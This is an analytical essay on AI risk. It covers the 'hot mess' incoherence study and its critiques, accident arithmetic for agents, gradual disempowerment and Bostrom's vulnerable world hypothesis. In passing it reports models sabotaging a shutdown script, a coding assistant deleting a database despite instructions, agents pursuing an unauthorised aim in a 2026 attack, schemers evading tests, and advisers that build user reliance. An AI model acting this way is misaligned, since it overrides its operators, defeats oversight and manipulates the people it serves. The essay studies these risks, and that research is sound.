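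His first evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Without knowing the hypothesis, five others ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence. The coherence group tended to give lower ranks to the entities that the intelligence group ranked higher.

This measures opinion, and the question about coherence mixed how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour with how much the entity undermines itself. A reader made this point in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique by RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong. A thermostat has one simple aim and Google has many, but that doesn't make Google self-defeating.

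### Consistent and random error

Statisticians split a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Error here is the average squared distance between the system's answers and the right answer. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 50 milligrams. One system always recommends 60, and another recommends 40 half the time and 60 the other half. Both are always off by 10 milligrams, so both have a mean squared error of 100. The first system's answers average 60 and never vary, so its error is all squared bias. The second system's answers average 50, so its bias is zero and its error is all variance.

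Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Error-incoherence is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. Averaging many answers from the second system would give nearly the right dose, but averaging wouldn't help with the first. Error-incoherence doesn't measure how often a system is wrong or how much harm it does.

### What the experiments found

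Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this split to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They did the work in summer 2025 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

| Test | Task | Standard for a right answer |
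|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | The correct option |
| MMLU | 5,700 general-knowledge questions | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems | Automatic tests of the repaired program |
| Safety questions | Questions on matters such as self-preservation | The answer that researchers labelled as aligned |
| Synthetic optimiser | Moving step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface | The lowest point |

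For multiple-choice questions, the researchers treated each answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. Their main measure used Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared distance gave similar results.

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. One commenter called this trivial because harder tasks take longer and produce more mistakes, but those mistakes could have been the same each time, as with a trick question. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question that were longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence.

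*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains this comparison differently. A short plausible argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support several. On this account, the correlation is real but comes from the questions, so it reveals nothing about the models. This is a fair objection to the multiple-choice results. It applies less obviously to SWE-bench, where attempts with more actions also had less consistent results even though there was no short list of options.

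The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. RobertM objected that the paper emphasised the exceptions, since error-incoherence in Gemma 3 fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

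Part of the rise on hard questions could come from the formula itself. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. With squared distance, its error is 2(1 − p) and its squared bias is 2(1 − p)², which leaves a variance of 2p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore exactly p, and it rises from 0 to 0.5 as the model improves from never being right to being right half the time. Larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on the hardest questions, which is where the rise appeared. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the raw data and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend.

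Size had a clearer effect on the synthetic optimiser. Hägele and colleagues used an ordinary optimisation program to produce 20,000 paths towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional version of a long, narrow valley. They trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate the steps. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. RobertM replies that the small models missed because they lacked ability, which is different from pursuing another goal.

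Averaging several answers, which researchers call ensembling, reduced error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 1 and variance is 3, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 3/16 and error-incoherence from 75 per cent to about 16 per cent. Letting the models reason more also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except with Sonnet 4. But averaging works only on answers that haven't been acted on, so it can't help once an agent has deleted a file.

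### Whether exam errors reveal goals

A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually lacks the knowledge to answer it. Giving the same wrong answer every time counts as bias, but it doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal. Most of the tests therefore measured the models' abilities rather than their goals. The safety questions come closer to measuring goals, but they only record a model's answers about what it would do.

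The measure could also miss a system that behaves well only until it can take control. If its few errors during testing were all random, its error-incoherence would be 1. RobertM makes this objection, and adds that the share of error due to variance does not measure how large the error is. If variance is 0.001 and bias is 0.000001, nearly all of the error is variance, but the system could still pursue a harmful goal that the test did not cover. One of the researchers replied in the comments on RobertM's post that a scheming system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct only if someone measures the system in the situations where it acts on its plan.

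Answers can also vary for harmless reasons. Graham and colleagues name two:

- Ambiguity: the question has several reasonable readings. In one experiment, models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers found that most of the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.
- Indifference: the model has no preference but has to choose. When researchers added a neutral option to questions about whose lives to save, GPT-4o chose it every time.

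Varying an action is sometimes the best way to reach a fixed goal. A poker player who always bluffed with the same hands would lose to anyone who noticed the pattern.

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and put each one to every model 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread as

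H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in position k. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If they divide equally between two positions, H is 0.69. Raising e to the power H turns this into an effective number of positions, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI held 1.06 effective positions on average. They took the same position all 20 times on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues do not conclude that these models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. The questions were also short, so the test has little bearing on whether errors become more random in long tasks. But it suggests that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the questions those studies used.

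The least consistent models in the study were those that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly, as stand-ins for dangerous AI. Their average H was 0.10 to 0.85 higher, and an increase of 0.85 means more than twice as many effective positions. One model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Another, trained on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked about their own identity as when they asked about the model's.

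This offers some support for the hot mess hypothesis, since these models misbehaved without a stable character behind it. However, the two least consistent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so the training may simply have damaged them. In a few trials, mixing harmless examples into the training data made other models as consistent as they had been before. A developer who accidentally trained a bad goal into a model, among billions of ordinary examples, might therefore produce a model far more consistent than these stand-ins.

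### Extending the trend to superintelligence

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect inconsistent failures from stronger systems. Language models don't start out as optimisers, so developers have to train them to pursue goals, which might be no easier than training them to pursue the right ones. Random errors also accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the researchers added that measured trends have often held from small models to large ones, and that he trusted such trends more than thought experiments.

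The first reason is weak by itself. RobertM points out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, but developers built them because they tried to. AI companies are also trying hard to build agents that can work towards a goal for weeks. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's original post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argued that less coherent systems would struggle to compete in the market. Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies push down the total number of errors, which leaves open what the remaining errors will look like. That is true, but a very capable system that made few errors of any kind would already be pursuing whatever training had taught it to pursue. The researchers have since conceded that they overstated what their results imply for superintelligence. One commenter who defended the paper still called it "extremely weak evidence"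 that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

Even a real trend towards incoherence would not rule out a takeover. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the ability a system can apply to a goal is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total ability grew a thousandfold while the coherent fraction fell from a half to a twentieth, the ability the system could apply to a goal would still grow a hundredfold. The notes also recommend asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. A reader added that the fate of gorillas depends on people, even though people often sabotage themselves.

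The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against the idea that AI failures are mostly noise, because hundreds of agents pursued the same unauthorised aim. But the agents were in constant contact, and error-incoherence compares independent attempts. Their aim was also close to one that training rewards, passing the test. Hägele and colleagues had expected this kind of failure to remain. They divide bias into two parts, how far a system departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. Greater capability should shrink the first part along with the variance, and they worry that the second would then dominate. The attack therefore fits the paper's advice to worry more about badly chosen training goals. It also suggests that a group can hold an aim steady even if its members could not do so alone, because they can remind and correct one another.

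### Accidents when every action is powerful

Random failures can still be catastrophic. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. For accidents of this kind,

expected harm = N × p × s,

where N is the number of actions, p is the chance that an action goes wrong, and s is the average harm when one does. One error in a billion actions sounds extremely safe. At a billion actions a day, it is one error a day on average. The chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent on any given day and 99.9 per cent over a week.

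Most errors would be harmless. If one in a million of them caused a catastrophe, this system would cause one about every 2,700 years. At a trillion actions a day, it would cause one about every 2.7 years. At a billion actions a day, the chance of a catastrophe would stay below 1 per cent per century only if fewer than about one action in 3.7 quadrillion (3.7 × 10¹⁵) were catastrophic.

Greater capability should lower the chance of error per action (p), but it is likely to raise the number of actions (N) and the harm per error (s). A chatbot's mistake is a false sentence, but a system that can act may do direct damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several such incidents, including one in which an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a customer's working database despite instructions not to. A near-omnipotent system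 might alter a planet's climate in a single action. If errors become ten times rarer while each does a thousand times more harm, expected harm rises a hundredfold.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had barely improved although accuracy had risen. One of their twelve measures scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. With a success rate of p, the score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds half of the time scores 0 and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall score because an average could make an agent look respectable even if it behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1 per cent. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The same figure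 per action would be far too lax for a system that takes a billion actions a day, because it would allow about one catastrophic error every day.

Random errors are less dangerous than a hostile plan in one respect, because they aren't directed at weaknesses. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten particular steps, and a malfunctioning system has an independent 1 in 100 chance of taking each one by accident. The chance that it takes all ten is 1 in 10²⁰, whereas a system pursuing the catastrophe would take them deliberately. But more powerful systems need fewer steps, which weakens this protection, and if one step is enough, the chance of an accidental catastrophe rises to 1 in 100.

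Independent checks also work much better against random errors than against an opponent. If three checkers each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and they err independently, all three will miss only one in a million. An opponent would search for the actions that all three miss, and even without an opponent, checkers built from the same model may overlook the same things. Engineers have decades of experience with such protections. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt one established method of accident analysis to AI, but they call its use for superintelligence an open question.

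People could not check this many actions themselves. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so a billion actions a day would need about 350,000 reviewers. People could examine only the actions that seemed most dangerous, and another AI system would probably have to select them.

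## Losing control while each system does its job

An AI system that selects which actions people review also determines which ones they never see. Even if it selects well, people have handed over part of the decision. Passive loss of control, in which people give up control by relying on AI, would consist of many such handovers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future this way, even if no AI system sought power and every one followed its instructions.

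### Why institutions serve people

People steer their institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence because institutions depend on them. Economies, states and cultures have always needed people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so they could not neglect people entirely. If AI systems did all this better and more cheaply, that protection would disappear. Deliberate influence would weaken too, because employers could ignore a strike by workers they didn't need.

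In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and pay for labour about 60 per cent. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI that was better than people at every kind of mental work would leave them far fewer tasks to move to. In the figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, the labour share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, with no sign yet of a decline in labour's role.

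Wages might rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. This happens in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. People might then live well on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, automated firms would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Chin models a similar path, from job losses to people being unable to afford basic necessities, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is deployed, by managing how society uses it and making sure people's needs are met.

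Culture has also depended on people to survive. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

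States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and officials can apply harsh rules leniently. An automated police force or civil service would not refuse, and it could detect and break up protests before they grew.

### A state that lives on automated firms

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it gets its income mainly from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such governments can be less attentive to the public. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to have a similar effect. Suppose, for example, that a country taxes wages and profits at 30 per cent, and automation triples its output but cuts wages to a tenth of their former level.

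| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 6 |
| Profits | 40 | 294 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Revenue lost if poor schools and clinics cut wages by a fifth | 3.6 (12%) | 0.36 (0.4%) |

Before automation, a government that neglected its people would soon have had a hole in its budget. Afterwards it would hardly notice.

The government could replace the lost wages by paying out 54 units a year, which would take 60 per cent of its revenue and leave people about as well off as before. But people would be in a weaker position, because the state lost money when wage earners became poorer and would now save money by paying them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because redistribution solves the economic problem by making people more dependent on a state that relies less on them.

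People in this country could still vote out a government that cut the payments. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Outside revenue removes one of a government's reasons to listen to its citizens but does not make it ignore them, and holding it accountable then depends more on elections and courts.

### How one loss leads to another

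Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a healthy state might correct a failing economy, or a healthy culture a failing state, can also spread harm from one system to another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both public policy and public attitudes. In the example above, automated firms supply 98 per cent of the government's revenue, so a minister who regulates them puts the budget at risk. The firms can also pay for campaigns and media, and voters who come to see AI managers as wiser than human ones may ask for fewer limits on them.

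Attempts to fix these problems can also create new weaknesses. A state with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content also has power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the state would reduce that danger, but it would make policy more vulnerable to the people or AI systems shaping voters' opinions.

Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how strong any of these effects are, so they cannot show that the harmful ones would outweigh the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) similarly argues from sociology that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it. There were signs of such resistance in 2026. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in the United States Congress to ban superintelligence, and in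 November protesters marched in London against extinction from AI, according to Common Dreams.

This makes a smooth and unopposed decline less likely, but Jedlička does not predict a safe outcome. He expects conflict and sudden reversals, perhaps before very powerful AI exists, because people will act on what they believe is coming. The expectation of superintelligence alone could set off a crisis, just as a rumour can start a run that ruins a sound bank. Protesters have the most power while governments and employers still need their cooperation.

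### When human review becomes the weakest step

Greater capability can make this problem worse even if every system is obedient. Suppose a reviewer judges 90 per cent of cases correctly and overrules an AI system whenever the two disagree. The final decisions are then 90 per cent correct, however good the system is. Review halves the number of errors if the system alone would have been right 80 per cent of the time, but multiplies it by ten if the system would have been right 99 per cent of the time. Review also delays decisions. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a decision that the system makes in one second takes 600 times as long.

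A more modest reviewer could still help by stepping in only when the system was wrong, but those cases get harder to recognise as the system improves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a reviewer needs: usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Without these, the reviewer's approval is mostly a formality. The paper suggests limiting what systems can do without further permission, so that people can concentrate on the decisions with the largest consequences.

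Competition discourages firms from keeping people in charge of major decisions. Suppose two firms have equally capable and obedient systems. One tells its system to make as much profit as possible. The other does the same but requires its managers to approve every major decision. Any plan open to the second firm is also open to the first, so the second can at best match the first's profit. If the firms start out equal, and the first grows by 10 per cent a year and the second by 5 per cent, the second has only 28 per cent of their combined business after 20 years. Its managers may decide to drop the approvals long before then. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on states, especially in defence and diplomacy. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that machines may soon replace, which would leave fewer people able to review anything.

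*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an AI assistant built to help one person can greatly reduce a bystander's control over their surroundings. Training the assistant to give equal weight to both people's control largely prevented this, but the user did significantly worse. Someone choosing an assistant for themselves would therefore have a reason to pick one trained to help only them. Unlike real people, the bystanders in these experiments did not adapt to what the assistant did.

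Laws can remove the disadvantage by requiring the same check of everyone. Regulators require airliners to carry two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with one. Such a rule works within one country or between countries that agree to it. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because firms and governments gain more from evading a ban as the banned automation becomes more valuable.

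Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He warned that AI could make nearly every field move faster than people can understand or monitor, and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model, a proof that other mathematicians were still checking, according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*.

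Wang added a day later that this path is not inevitable. He said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for AI that improves itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should require it to, as Common Dreams reported. This criticism is fair. Wang's post is good evidence that the head of a leading laboratory considers a handover possible, but a warning does not change the position of a company that slows down alone.

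### Dependence without superintelligence

A society can put itself in danger well before it loses all influence. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and access that a single trigger, such as misalignment or a malfunction, could cause a disaster. People could create this state by deliberately putting capable systems in charge of important work, the systems could create it by extending their own access, or both could happen together.

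Such a society might go for years without an accident, a condition Stix and colleagues call "suspended" loss of control. They consider it unstable because every new ability, permission or use is another chance for an accident. An accident-free record would not prove that the systems were safe, and no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults. They recommend delaying the state of vulnerability for as long as possible and then relying on several layers of protection. The concept has no measurable threshold, so a government could not easily tell whether its country had crossed it. But it gives people who doubt that gradual disempowerment would reach its last stages a reason to worry about the early ones, because the same handovers would make a takeover easier and a large accident more likely.

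Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence on AI can be dangerous even if no system is better than people at everything. They describe two ways failures can spread. Several services can fail at once because they share a weakness, for example if hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model. One failure can also cause another, as when a power cut stops the telephones and repair crews can no longer coordinate.

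Shared weaknesses are easy to miss because they don't necessarily change the average amount of damage. Suppose ten essential services each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, the chance that all ten services fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten depend on one model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 in 100.

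Even a failure of all ten services would probably not end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many different places and circumstances and that some could adapt, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow also has to explain why nobody recovers. They apply the same standard to disempowerment, which is permanent only if people can no longer take back the decisions they delegated. They give no probabilities, but they identify measures that would help, such as using different models for different services and keeping staff who can still do the work by hand.

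### Whether aligned advisers would prevent it

Tom Davidson raises the main objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. If AI systems are truly aligned, people can ask them where events are heading. Presidents and chief executives would want truthful advice about threats to their power, and would change course if they learned they were about to lose it. Only a few dozen people control the leading companies and governments, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. AI could also help them negotiate.

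Davidson also doubts that people would run out of money. If AI systems cannot own property, all income goes to the people who own the machines. If they earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy might keep those wages very low, and governments could tax them. People would then remain the main customers, and culture would still have to appeal to them. He accepts that most people could lose their influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs. But he guesses that the loss of all human power, with alignment solved, is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, personally estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result.

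Owning capital is less secure than Davidson's argument suggests. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments needs the state to keep protecting those investments. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to new entrepreneurs. Formal authority can also lose its force. British laws still need the monarch's approval, but Parliament has made the real decisions for centuries. That example also supports Davidson, because it took a civil war and a revolution to reduce the monarchs' power, and they knew they were losing it.

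A warning also helps only if people can act on it. Governments have had detailed scientific advice about climate change for decades and still argue about who should pay. An honest adviser might tell a chief executive that everyone would be safer if all companies slowed down, but that the board would replace her if she slowed down alone. Whom the adviser serves matters too, because a system aligned with a ministry might protect the ministry's interests against the minister's. Davidson's answer is strongest if two or three companies lead the field, and weaker if many do.

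Davidson himself describes such a crowded world when he tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting the models for particular markets. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify their choices. More cautious people use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. No system in this scenario seeks power, but many are not fully truthful, so Davidson counts it as mild misalignment. He is unsure that this would last, because people would also use AI to improve alignment.

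Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies how even a system that can only give advice might gain control. Let ε be the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. After each exchange it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η measures how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. For example, if η is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and the person starts with no reliance at all, the share rises to 38 per cent after 10 exchanges and 70 per cent after 30, and eventually settles at 83 per cent.

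Oberman proves that as this share grows, the outcome people can guarantee themselves, whatever the adviser says, gets worse or stays the same. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. Advice can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the person was already going to do, so checking each message for bad advice would not reveal the problem. An adviser rewarded for approval may benefit from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so developers who tested only short sessions would see nothing wrong. An outside limit on the adviser's influence would reduce the loss, and erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance.

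Davidson assumes an adviser that is aligned and truthful, while Oberman's theorem concerns the worst an adviser could do, so the theorem does not refute him. But it shows that training for approval might not produce the adviser he assumes. The model also leaves out much of what makes advice useful. People in it either follow a recommendation or ignore it, and they never use what they hear to make a better plan of their own.

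Reliance can also be good for people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots in real life, does not treat deference as harmful or disempowering in itself. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice is more likely to get well, which is what she wants. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a wiser, aligned system could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues also accept some delegation, and one of their proposals is to give people AI delegates that represent them faithfully and can keep up with automated firms and governments. People would need to be able to replace a delegate that served them badly, and everyone would need one of similar quality. If only governments and large companies had the most capable delegates, everyone else would end up with even less influence.

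## Obedient systems in human hands

An AI delegate that faithfully represents its owner will also help an owner who wants to do harm. If researchers solved alignment in the sense that every AI system did what its operator wanted, people would no longer have to fear systems with goals of their own, but they could still use obedient systems to harm each other. If millions of people each had an obedient superintelligence, one of them might use it to cause a catastrophe, and if only a handful had one, they might use it to rule everyone else.

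### Nielsen's argument about power

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, and that whether a person or the machine wields that power matters much less. His earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), argues that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm in the service of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

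The argument runs as follows:

1. Deep knowledge of nature can both help and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, and it also led to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the benefits without the knowledge behind the bombs.
2. A superintelligence would speed up discovery and supply expertise that few people have today. It might therefore uncover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to kill most of humanity.
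3. Safeguards inside individual systems will not hold. Armed forces and many open-source developers will want systems without them, and removing them is cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found in 2023 that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.
4. Alignment work makes AI systems more attractive to customers and governments. This brings money into the industry, so superintelligence arrives sooner, and the world has less time to prepare.

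Nielsen's main example of the last step is RLHF. It made ChatGPT polite enough for the general public, which adopted it at record speed, and that success drew huge amounts of capital and talent into a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. This is a judgement, since nobody can test how the past few years would have gone without RLHF.

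He argues that people confuse having control over a superintelligence with being safe from it, though he does not say that AI systems could never escape control or that alignment is useless. In his view, safety is a property of a system in a particular environment. To become safe from fire, for example, towns needed different buildings, alarms and fire brigades as well as safer matches.

### Replies to the argument

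One reply is that humanity has usually dealt with dangerous technologies as they appeared. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nielsen accepts that this approach has worked thousands of times and expects it to keep working for a while. He adds that if someone in 5000 BCE had heard that each person would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have expected general ruin, but people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. But he argues that these institutions took a long time to develop, and that nobody has shown that governance will improve as quickly as AI does.

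The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if AI development leads to a singleton, the outcome depends on what that single system or ruler wants, so alignment is the goal after all. This is a good objection, because a singleton that controlled every laboratory would remove the third step of the argument. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only one part of making superintelligence safe, and one that companies will pay for anyway. He thinks the focus on alignment has probably made a singleton less likely but sped up its arrival, and he calls the matter complicated.

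His claim that companies will pay for alignment is only partly convincing. A company loses customers if its chatbot insults them, so it has a strong reason to prevent that. It has a weaker commercial reason to find out whether a system would stay loyal once it was strong enough to rebel. Work on that question may therefore be scarce even if total spending on alignment is high.

Developers could also align systems to avoid creating technologies that institutions cannot handle. A superintelligence should be good at foreseeing such dangers, since people have often foreseen them. Scientists recently warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Several of them abandoned their own research on the subject before anyone had made such an organism. But such alignment protects the world only if every sufficiently capable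 system follows the same rule, and Nielsen's third step gives reasons to doubt that they all would.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Whether such power would be catastrophic depends partly on what remains to be discovered. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

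The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited policing: states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
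- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because such losses would already justify drastic countermeasures.

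Nick Bostrom's central thought experiment concerns Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead build one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would have to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but explaining why would spread the secret. If physics departments were closed, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Eventually the method would leak or someone else would discover it, and people would start destroying cities. Humanity avoided this because nuclear bombs turned out to require materials that are hard to make, which nobody knew in advance.

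Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
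| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet |

For Type 1, the ease of an attack and the damage it does both matter. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If a year's work by the same five people could instead produce a disease that killed billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years under present conditions.

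In Type 2a, sane leaders can have reason to start a catastrophe. During the Cold War, a first strike was pointless because the other side could retaliate from submarines that its enemy could not find. If some technology had made the submarines easy to track, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other would. In Type 2b, the harm comes from many people's actions combined, each of which matters little by itself. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into a harmful practice.

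The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test illustrates the hidden dangers of Type 0. Scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the atmosphere had been able to burn and they had made a similar mistake, they would not have discovered it until the first test.

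An obedient superintelligence could bring any of these closer. It could give an amateur the skills of a weapons laboratory, or find an enemy's submarines. It might be better than people at noticing hidden dangers, but it would also run many more experiments.

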